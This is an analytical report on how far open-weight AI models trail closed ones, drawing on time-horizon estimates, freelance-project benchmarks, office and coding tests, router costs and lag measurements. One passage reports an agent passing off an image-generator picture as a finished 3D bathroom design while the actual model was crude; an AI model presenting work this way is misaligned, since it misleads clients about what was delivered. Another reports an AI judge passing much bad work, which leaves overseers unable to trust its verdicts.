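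The thresholds are also very uncertain. Cotra gives a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which is wide partly because only 31 of METR's 228 tasks at the time took people eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would shift open and closed models together, so it would affect Mozilla's eight-hour figure more than its ratio.

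The ratio is weakest in its open-weight data. Mozilla cites version 1.1 of METR's measurements, which contained no Chinese models when louismegatron looked, so Mozilla's trend for open-weight models probably rests on a few older results. METR also has to find an outside company to host each open-weight model it tests, and a poor host could make a model look worse than it is.

A rough update is still possible. If the lag is 4.4 months and closed horizons double every 3.6 months, the ratio rises to about 2.3, and a frontier horizon of 40 hours implies about 17 hours for the best open-weight model. Starting instead from Kimi K2 Thinking's one-hour horizon and applying the 3.9-month doubling time that Mozilla fitted to open models gives about eight hours by November 2026. Both estimates are far longer than a person takes to write an email or plan a week's meals.

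To estimate roughly what this implies for short tasks, suppose a model with horizon H succeeds at a task of length t with probability H/(H + t), which is one half when t equals H. On a half-hour task, a model with a 40-hour horizon would succeed about 99 percent of the time, and an open-weight model with a 17-hour horizon about 97 percent. Both would clear 95 percent, but the open-weight model would fail more than twice as often.

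Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with task length, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Many everyday tasks are in this range, so knowing that they are short barely helps predict which of them a model can do.

METR's tasks also come with full instructions and a clear test of success, and most office work has neither. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs on their own staff's work, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares these data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. According to Faisal's summary of the comparison, the actual horizons were about 16 and 9 minutes. Work at an AI company is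 hardly typical, but if frontier models fail at one in five such tasks, they still have plenty of room to improve, and a better model would be worth having even for short jobs.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an AI agent can complete a whole paid job. It contains 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, video animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They represent over 6,000 hours of professional work worth more than $140,000, or an average of about 25 hours and $600 a project. Experts inspect every result by hand because software can't reliably decide whether an architectural plan, for example, is correct, according to Scale Labs. The score is the share of projects on which they rate the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

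In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. In November Anthropic announced a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of either Anthropic's Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Better models explain only part of the rise, because each agent in the July results also had a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise its work.

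Every model in the July results is closed, and a search found no score for an open-weight one. If the best open-weight model in November performed like the best closed model of four months earlier, it would have completed about 16 percent of the projects when Fable 5.2 completed 41 percent. This is a guess, but it shows why people who agree on the lag can disagree about whether it matters. A lag of a few months makes no difference on tasks that every recent model can do, but it matters a great deal on tasks where scores have more than doubled since the summer.

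Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a benchmark of long tax jobs, includes both open-weight and closed models. In the middle of its table, the open-weight GLM 5.3 scores 21.4 percent, just behind the closed GPT 6.1 Sol at 22 percent. Kimi K3 scores 13.4 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 6.9 percent. A company that chose GLM 5.3 would lose little compared with GPT 6.1 Sol, but one that chose DeepSeek for its popularity would get about a third as many jobs done as it would with GLM 5.3.

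Supporters of open models can rightly reply that 25-hour animation projects are hardly anyone's everyday use of AI. They can also point out that even frontier models fail at much of this work. Fable 5.2 fell short on nearly 59 percent of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its employees. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Where no model is good enough, a person has to do the work anyway, so the frontier model's lead is worth much less.

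The index still has some bearing on everyday tasks despite this reply. Its projects are well defined and self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, so in that respect they are easier than ordinary office work. The Center for AI Safety also found that the agents' success rate was flat or rose slightly with the time a professional had needed. Some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music, was still beyond the agents, so the fact that a task takes a person only ten minutes doesn't show that an open-weight model can do it.

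### What people ask for when models improve

People mostly ask an AI for things they think it can do, so records of their requests make the models they already use look more capable than they are. Suppose someone has 100 jobs a month that an AI might help with, tries 60 of them and succeeds with 57. The model covers 95 percent of requests but 57 percent of jobs. Then a better model comes out, and the person starts trying 80. If the old model could still do only the original 57, its coverage of requests falls to 71 percent.

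One developer on Hacker News describes using cheaper models extensively in the summer of 2025 and supervising them closely. The developer now prefers to think about product design and have the model build whole features, and finds that models at the level of Anthropic's mid-range Sonnet can't do this reliably alone. Another user could probably do most of the same work with GPT-5.0 as with GPT-5.6, but it would take more troubleshooting and much more time. Coverage barely changed between the two models for that user, who would still find going back unthinkable.

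METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that gives some idea of how much time a better model can save. It randomly gave people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and eight working hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight. Both models are closed, but the newer one was ahead by a matter of months, much like the lead that supporters of open models call unimportant. The task favors the stronger model, because a script can nearly always be improved a little, unlike an everyday task such as a parking appeal.

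Growth in demand is a good reason to distrust any fixed percentage. It is a weaker reason to pay for a frontier model, because people whose needs stay the same lose nothing by waiting, and open-weight models keep improving too. Only people who want the new kind of help now lose out.

### Rare tasks and unnoticed errors

A percentage of tasks counts a dinner recipe and a tax dispute equally. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 95 are worth $1 each to the user and five are worth $50 each. A model that does the 95 and fails the five has 95 percent coverage by number of tasks but 28 percent by value. These values are invented, but the pattern is fairly common. For example, most questions to a doctor are about minor complaints, but people don't choose a doctor based on skill at handling those.

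The Hacker News thread includes an ordinary task for which one good answer was probably worth more than a month of polished emails. A user in Germany misread the cents on a letter from the tax office and thought the sum at stake was ten times larger than it was. GPT-5.6 wrongly answered that there was nothing to do. Fable interpreted the problem correctly, and the user realised the mistake and arranged a temporary solution.

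A frontier model can be worth paying for even if it prevents only a few failures. Suppose someone makes 300 requests a month and can choose between a free open-weight model and a frontier model that costs $20 a month. If the free model fails on one more request in a hundred, it causes three extra failures a month, and the subscription pays for itself if each failure costs the user more than about $7. A bad recipe probably costs less than that, but a missed tax deadline would cost much more.

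Companies with routers already try to compromise by using an open-weight model for most tasks and a frontier model for the hard ones. This requires somebody to recognise the hard tasks in advance, and the tax letter would have looked like a simple question about a number. If the user can't tell afterwards that the answer was wrong, they also have no reason to ask a second model.

One project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and realistic pictures of it. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client who looked only at the picture might have missed the problem and accepted the job.

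Using another AI to check the work doesn't solve this yet. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human experts on the overall success rate of earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while the experts accepted 6.25 percent. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help a company choose between them, but it would pass a lot of bad work.

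None of this shows that open-weight models make more of these hidden errors than closed ones. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are both closed, and a more capable model may be better at producing wrong answers that look right. To show that the frontier lead protects ordinary users, someone would have to give both kinds of model the same everyday requests and have experts look for mistakes the users missed.

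## The case for deciding task by task

Open-weight models can match the best closed models at one kind of work and trail them badly at another, so a single percentage may be wrong for almost everybody. Suppose an open-weight model can handle 98 percent of writing requests and 60 percent of long agentic tasks. It would cover 96 percent of requests for someone who sends one long agentic task for every nineteen writing requests, but only 79 percent for someone who splits requests evenly between the two.

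Mozilla takes roughly this approach to Moonshot's Kimi K3. It groups the model's results by whether open models lead or tie, the outcome is contested, or closed models still lead.

### Kimi K3 against closed models

K3 ranked first in front-end coding, where developers vote on website and interface code without knowing which model wrote it, and led in six of the seven categories. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, Mozilla lists K3 at 88.3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8, nearly a tie. On FrontierSWE, which uses real software-engineering tickets, K3 scored 81.2 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 86.6. K3 trailed most clearly on GDPval-AA v2, a test of professional work, where it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5.

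Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* lists Moonshot's own results on many more tests. The table below adds some of them, along with an office-work test that Artificial Analysis ran.

| Test | Kind of work | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line jobs | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | Moonshot |
| FrontierSWE | Software tickets | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | Moonshot |
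| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | Moonshot |
| SWE-Marathon | Long software jobs | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | Moonshot |
| BrowseComp | Research on the web | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 | Moonshot |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning over long documents | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | Moonshot |
| AA-Briefcase (Elo) | Office projects | 1543 | 1574 | 1501 | Artificial Analysis |

Each of the three models comes first on at least one of the four coding tests. K3 beats Sol by ten points on FrontierSWE but loses to it by more than five on DeepSWE, so even coding is too broad to judge as a single task.

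A developer has an interest in how its own model scores, and Mozilla labels its comparison "Mostly vendor-run"; only the front-end votes and GDPval-AA are independent. SemiAnalysis notes that the Terminal-Bench score comes from Kimi Code, Moonshot's own harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). A developer can tune a harness to suit its model, though this seems to have mattered little on DeepSWE, where K3 scored 67.5 in Kimi Code and 67.3 in another harness. The closed models also ran under somewhat different conditions. According to Tabbit, Fable 5 had a fallback, and Sol's cybersecurity safeguards could interfere with its work.

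The independent office tests also rank the models differently. K3 scored highest, at 53 percent, on AutomationBench-AA, which tests workflows across business software, according to *kimi k3 reveals how a giant frontier ai model works*. On AA-Briefcase, models search thousands of files and produce spreadsheets, presentations and mock-ups. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 met 51 percent of the grading criteria, compared with 56 percent for Fable 5 and 42 percent for Sol. But K3's rating for presentation was 189 points below Sol's, which means judges would prefer the look of Sol's work about three times in four. For the same project, someone who needs the right numbers might choose K3, while someone who has to show slides to a client might choose Sol.

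Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company reports on the Kimi blog that the model scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The test has 66 tasks, so K3.1 Pro trails Opus by about half a task. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside the company could check these figures until it released the weights, which are now on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page.

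The absolute scores on an independent coding test are less flattering. FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept a model's change to it. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 25.5 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 25.7 percent, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28 percent. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked five other closed models above Argon overall.

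Closed models are uneven too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but found it bad at software engineering. A company that buys the top-ranked closed model for everything may therefore get worse results on some of its work than it would have with another model.

### What 92 Elo points mean

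GDPval-AA has 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The models can search the web and run code, and they produce finished files. A judge compares two models' files for the same task, without seeing the models' names, and picks the better submission or declares a tie. The judges are three AI models from leading labs, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, although Mozilla describes the test as expert-graded.

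Artificial Analysis turns these choices into Elo ratings, a system that began in chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If model A is D points above model B, then:

**expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))**

A win counts as one point and a tie as half. When the rating gap D is 0, the expected score is one half, and when D is 400, it is ten elevenths, or odds of ten to one. For a gap of 92 points, the expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.23)), or about 0.63, so the judges should prefer Fable 5 to K3 by about 63 to 37. This figure is predicted from matches among many models, not counted from matches between these two.

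The size of the gap also depends on who reports it. Tabbit gives Moonshot's figures as 1747 for Fable 5 and 1686 for K3. That 61-point gap corresponds to an expected 59 to 41 split in Fable 5's favor in head-to-head comparisons.

Relative coverage counts every task on which K3 is no worse than Fable 5, including ties, so the same Elo gap is consistent with a relative coverage of anywhere from 37 to 74 percent. Without any ties, K3 would be no worse on 37 tasks in a hundred. If 20 of the hundred comparisons were ties, K3 would win 27 and be no worse on 47. If K3 never won and got all its points from ties, it would be no worse on 74.

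Absolute coverage could be almost anything. A client might happily accept both reports, with the judge preferring one for its layout, or both might contain an error that would have cost the client money. AI judges also disagree with human experts on some of the work they grade. The 92 points do show that K3 was noticeably behind on this kind of work, while it was hardly behind on command-line jobs.

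### Long documents, cancer treatment and other languages

The largest gap Mozilla reports is in finding several facts hidden in a text of a million tokens, or about 1,500 pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro found 41 percent. Anyone searching a company's archive in one go would notice the difference, but a tenancy agreement is far shorter. DeepSeek's result also may not hold for other open-weight models. In Moonshot's table, K3 is slightly ahead of both Fable 5 and Sol on a different test of long documents.

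In one test of cancer treatment decisions, two closed models had the highest rates of dangerous errors. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models, five of them open-weight, on 2,005 decisions, most based on US clinical guidelines. They counted a hard failure when a model went ahead although the guidelines called for more information, or chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible. GPT-5.5 did this on 20.6 percent of the guideline questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 20.9 percent. The other seven models, including all the open-weight ones, ranged from 4.2 to 7.7 percent.

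But two of those seven cautious models were closed, so the difference is really in how readily a model acts without asking, rather than whether it is open or closed. About 84 percent of the guideline questions required the model to ask for something before acting, which favors cautious models. A user who only wanted a birthday message would find the same habit tiresome.

The cautious models also performed poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model, had the best guideline score at 37.2 percent, and the open-weight GLM-5.1 came second at 32.5 percent. GLM-5.1 had 87 percent of Sonnet's score but still failed two-thirds of the questions. On decisions from published colorectal cancer cases, GLM-5.1 scored 33.8 percent and Sonnet 28 percent. All nine models date from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

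The gap between open-weight and closed models can widen in languages other than English. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, tested seven models as agents on a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar, in English and ten other languages. Outside English, scores fell by 8.8 to 9.9 points for the closed models and 11.9 to 18.4 points for the open-weight ones.

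| Model | English | Average of ten other languages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 82.7 | 73.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 68.4 | 58.5 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) | 62.2 | 53.4 | 8.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 66.5 | 54.2 | 12.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 63.3 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (open-weight) | 62.2 | 50.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B (open-weight) | 56.6 | 38.2 | 18.4 |

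Kimi K2.6 reached 80 percent of Opus 4.7's score in English and 74 percent in the other languages, so a coverage figure from English users would probably be too high for people in Japan or India. Three of the four open-weight models are small enough to run on a laptop, and their size may explain part of the difference. Translation errors also account for some of the loss. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 35 percent of Opus's loss to translation errors, 55 percent to genuine failures by the model, and the rest to grading errors.

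The type of task mattered even more than the language. In English, K2.6 was almost level with Opus at searching for information (94.3 to 95.6), and in the other languages it was slightly ahead. When the user's request was ambiguous, K2.6 succeeded on 42.8 percent of the English tasks and Opus on 71.6. A person could use either model to find last month's electricity bill, but would be better off with Opus for a request like "move my meeting with Anna" when there are two Annas in the contacts.

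K2.6 scored close to zero in the harness that ran the other six models because that harness dropped parts of the model's output, so Caciolai and colleagues ran it in a different one. A company using the first harness would have concluded that the model was useless.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

People who ask for a date, a dosage or a legal deadline often can't tell a correct answer from a confident guess. AA-Omniscience tests models for such guesses with 3,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis has another model grade each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The hallucination rate is the share of incorrect answers among all the questions the model did not answer correctly. A model can lower this rate without answering more questions correctly, by declining questions it would otherwise get wrong.

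The rate varies widely among closed models. Artificial Analysis reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and a few weeks earlier 50 percent for Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. Suppose each model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, a model with a rate of 59 percent would give about 24 wrong answers, and one with a rate of 4 percent would give one or two.

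A search found no comparable figures for current open-weight models, so it's unclear whether they guess more or less than closed ones. But closed models vary so widely that a model's licence would be a poor predictor of how often it guesses. For quick factual questions, a user who can't check the answers might reasonably prefer a model that gets fewer right but declines to answer instead of guessing.

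### How a router divides the work

A company that accepts the task-by-task view needs an automatic way to choose a model for each request, because its employees won't read benchmark tables every time. Software called a router does this. It estimates how hard a request is, for example from its length, its subject and how models did on similar requests, and then picks the cheapest model likely to succeed. The software can also check the model's answer. If the answer fails, the router sends the request to a stronger model.

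The check depends on the task. For code, the software can run tests, and for a figure copied from an invoice, it can compare the answer with the document. For a letter or a summary it usually has to rely on an AI judge or wait for the user to complain. Some systems skip the estimate, try the cheap model on everything and escalate whatever fails the check. Their expected cost is:

**cost per task = c + k + e × F**

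Here c is the cost of the cheap model, k the cost of the check, e the share of tasks that the system escalates and F the cost of the frontier model.

Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page gives an average cost of $2.11 per task in the firm's index. Opus 5.5 costs 2.8 times as much, or about $5.91, according to 송 (2026) in the Korean news outlet Wikitree. Suppose that each check costs 20 cents and the system escalates 20 of every 100 tasks to Opus. For 100 tasks, K3.1 Pro costs $211, the checks cost $20 and the escalated tasks cost $118. The total is $349, which is 41 percent less than the $591 it would cost to use Opus for every task.

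Trying the cheap model first saves money as long as e is below 1 − (c + k)/F, or about 61 percent in this example. A router that could identify the 20 hard tasks in advance would save more, because it would send them straight to Opus and skip the checks, bringing the total to about $287. Actual savings may be smaller, because real tasks vary in price and the escalated ones are likely to be the expensive ones. Escalated tasks also take longer, because the user waits for both models.

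Token prices are a poor guide to the cost per task. K3.1 Pro's tokens cost half as much as Opus 5.5's (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), which would suggest a smaller saving per task than 송 reports. By contrast, the older K3 cost more to run than Opus 4.8 on AA-Briefcase and took nearly an hour per task.

A router can also improve quality, since different models fail on different tasks. In the cancer study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone solved 34.2 percent of all the questions. Adding the open-weight MiniMax M2.7 would have raised this to 45.3 percent if a router had always picked the better model for each question, even though MiniMax ranked only fifth on the guideline questions. With all nine models, a perfect router could have reached 57.9 percent. No real router chooses that well, and none of the models solved the remaining 42.1 percent.

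### Failures that nobody escalates

The main weakness of this approach is that a system only escalates the failures it detects. Suppose K3.1 Pro fails on 20 of the hundred tasks, but the check detects only 12 of them. The company then pays for 12 escalations instead of 20, and its bill falls from $349 to $302. Eight users receive a bad answer, while the lower bill makes the router look more efficient.

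The company's records would also be misleading. They would show that 88 tasks in a hundred were never escalated to the frontier model, and a manager could easily report this as 88 percent coverage when the real figure is 80. A check that approved everything would suggest 100 percent coverage. False alarms lower the estimate because they escalate tasks that the cheap model did correctly. An escalation rate is therefore a poor measure of coverage unless somebody has tested the check.

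Tests catch many failures in code, so the failures that go unnoticed are more likely to be plausible wrong answers, like the one about the German tax letter.

### Glean's parallel runs

One way to find missed failures is to give some requests to several models even when nothing seems wrong. Glean, which sells an AI assistant to large organisations, does this to improve its router. Its chief executive, Arvind Jain, described the practice in Latent Space's *Frontier Model Cost and Open-Weights Popularity is Driving Demand for Model Routing*. The user gets an answer from the model the router chose, but Glean also runs the same task on other models, some a little cheaper and some a little more expensive. AI judges then compare the results to assess the router's choice. Glean does this for only "a small fraction" of real use, but Jain says that is more than enough to train the router.

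Glean also learns from its customers' behaviour. Employees can choose their own model, and Glean can see when they are dissatisfied with one and switch to another. The parallel runs can catch some failures that users don't notice.

Logs like these could measure coverage much better than benchmarks or traffic figures can. The requests are real, so nobody has to guess what people want from AI at work. Several models do the same task, so their results can be compared task by task, as relative coverage requires. If Glean randomly sampled 1,000 requests and found that an open-weight model did no worse than a frontier model on 950 of them, the sampling error would be only about 1.4 percentage points either way.

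The practice Jain describes would need some changes before it could be used to estimate coverage. Glean compares the chosen model with others of slightly different price, so a hard request that goes to a frontier model may never reach a much cheaper open-weight one. The estimate would have to include those requests, since an open-weight model is most likely to fail them. Some tasks are also awkward to run twice, such as emailing a customer, where both models can draft the message but only one should send it.

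The results would depend on Glean's setup as well as on the models. Glean uses a smaller model named Waldo to collect the relevant company documents before it calls a large one. Latent Space points out that a cheaper model with the right documents may do better than a frontier model with irrelevant ones. An open-weight model could therefore do well at Glean but worse for someone who pastes a question into a chat window. Glean's requests also come from office workers, so they are weak evidence of what people ask at home.

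Outsiders can hardly check any of this, because the requests contain customers' confidential information and Glean can't simply publish them for others to grade the answers. Readers would have to trust its sample, its judges and its choice of models. Glean also has a stake in the outcome, because it sells routing as a way to save money. Tony Gentilcore, a Glean founder, says Glean averages $0.45 per task, compared with $1.84 for Anthropic's Claude Cowork, but the article doesn't say whether the tasks were the same or how many of them succeeded.

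Glean could still publish aggregate figures without exposing any customer. The most useful would be the share of randomly chosen requests on which an open-weight model did no worse, broken down by type of task, and how often human reviewers agreed with the AI judges.

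## How far behind open-weight models are

Glean's logs are private, so people who argue about open-weight models mostly rely on two summary figures. One is the point gap, the difference in score between the best open-weight model and the best closed one on a combined index such as the Intelligence Index. The other is the lag, the time an open-weight model takes to match a score after a closed model first reaches it. On a chart of scores over time, the point gap is the vertical distance between the two lines and the lag is the horizontal distance.

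The lag in months and the gap in points can change independently. Suppose closed models gain one point a month and open-weight models are six months behind, so the gap is six points. If closed models speed up to two points a month and open-weight models stay six months behind, the gap grows to twelve points. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's own index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. A four-month lag therefore corresponds to a gap of nearly twice as many points as it would have in 2023.

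### How an index puts many benchmarks on one scale

A benchmark stops being useful once every good model gets nearly everything right, so comparing models from different years requires linking old benchmarks to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It links them through models that were tested on more than one. If the same models score 80 percent on one benchmark and 30 percent on another, the second is harder, and a good score on it should count for more.

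The method resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the original version, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula. C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability:

**expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

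A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. But to go from 20 to 80 percent, a model must gain about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch's software searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores at once, without using release dates or company names. Adding ten to every capability and every difficulty would leave the expected scores the same, so the scores can't determine where the scale starts. Epoch therefore fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

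Because the ECI is a single number, two models with the same score could also be good at quite different things, as Kimi K3 and its closed rivals were. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index's statistical model from one skill to four, partly because some tests that are trivial for people are hard for AI.

Artificial Analysis has two indices of general capability. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of difficult current tests, which the firm replaces over time. According to the firm's *AI Trends*, the newer Progress Index uses the same family of methods as the ECI to allow comparisons between models released years apart.

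### Raschka's count of days

Raschka used the Progress Index to calculate the lag in December 2026. The method is to take an open-weight model's score and look back to the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded it.

On 3 December Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it grew by 29 days between then and 3 December. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so 64 and 93 days can both be correct figures for the same model.

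The lag was 52 days if counted instead from 23 October, when, as Willison noted, Moonshot began to sell access to K3.1 Pro. That figure is relevant to a customer who is happy to use Moonshot's servers, but not to a hospital that has to run the model on its own servers.

The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. A company that rules out Chinese models is therefore about six months behind the frontier instead of three. Raschka's figures show no steady trend in the lag at release, which was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

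The point gap can change even faster. In October K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, three points behind the leader, Opus 5.5. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap widened because Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, though revisions to the index may account for some of the change.

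### Epoch's average since January 2026

Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and averaged the results, so that the estimate would not depend on a single day. On average, the best open-weight model was four months and 8 ECI points behind, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

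The four-month figure depends on a generous definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times with randomly resampled benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If Epoch had required the open model's score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. Epoch also compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. One could therefore describe the same gap as four, six or eight and a half months.

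An open-weight model's lag depends on which closed model the analyst compares it with, because closed models improve in jumps and an open-weight model often scores between two of them. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 in Epoch's data, above GPT-5 at 150 and below Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. GPT-5 came out eight and a half months before K2.6, and Gemini 3 Pro came out five months before.

Epoch AI's more recent figures are for particular skills. Its *Open-weight models* lists a lag of 6 to 7 months in cybersecurity in October and about 7 months on a furniture assembly test in September. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found in July that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short cyber tasks. On a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20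 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other skills from these results.

### Does catch-up time halve with each generation?

The research firm SemiAnalysis believes the lag is shrinking fast. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into the early scaling, reasoning and agentic eras. They use different benchmarks for each era, because a test that separated good models from bad ones in 2023 is too easy by 2026. They set the best result in the era to 100, score the other models relative to it and average the benchmarks with equal weight. They measure the lag as the time from the first closed model of the era until an open-weight model beats its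 score.

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight model that caught up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

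(The 17 months count from March 2023, when OpenAI began to offer GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers.)

The lag halved from 17 months to 8.5, then fell by roughly half again if the latest figure is 4.8 months, or by less than a third if it is 6. With only three eras, a different choice of first model could easily change the pattern. The measure also ignores what closed developers do after the era begins. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, so by the time K2.6 caught up with Opus 4.5, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

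Kimi K3 beats Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite score, but they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. They say this is because Anthropic has built better products around Fable, and because developers can raise their scores on public benchmarks by building training exercises that closely resemble the tests.

They also consider whether closed developers now hold models back for longer, which would make open-weight models appear to catch up faster. They estimate that Anthropic's Mythos may have finished training 114 days before the release of Fable, but the gap for GPT-4 was 218 days, so longer delays probably don't explain the trend. Because of these delays, open-weight developers are further behind closed ones in research than the lag suggests. That makes little difference to users, who can't choose an unreleased model.

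### The lag on private and public tests

In the spring of 2026, researchers including the people who run WeirdML measured the lag on each of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The questions in private benchmarks are kept unpublished so that developers can't easily train on them. The best open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones.

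The researchers set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5 percent. They measure the lag from when the first closed model crosses a threshold to when the first open-weight model does. For example, o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, which gives a lag of 4.3 months. The researchers count each pair of models only once per benchmark. They also drop a threshold if an untested model would probably have crossed it first and changed the lag a lot. Claude Opus 4.7 made the first round of these judgements. The researchers overruled some of them, always to include data that Opus had rejected, and ended up with about 110 data points.

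The researchers assign each lag to the date of the open-weight model's release and leave out gaps that haven't closed yet. The measure therefore shows only how old the gaps were when open-weight models closed them. Someone deciding whether to wait for an open-weight model would rather know how long it will take to match today's best closed model, but nobody can measure that until it happens.

This method can produce longer lags than Raschka's. Suppose one closed model scores 40 percent in January, another scores 50 percent in March, and no open-weight model reaches 40 percent until September, when one scores 50. Raschka would count six months, from March. The threshold method would average those six months with the eight months since January, giving a lag of seven. In the same way, it put Kimi K2.5 about ten months behind at one threshold of the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, although the model's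 overall lag was shorter.

But the researchers used this method for both kinds of benchmark, so it can't explain why the lag was almost twice as long on the private ones.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

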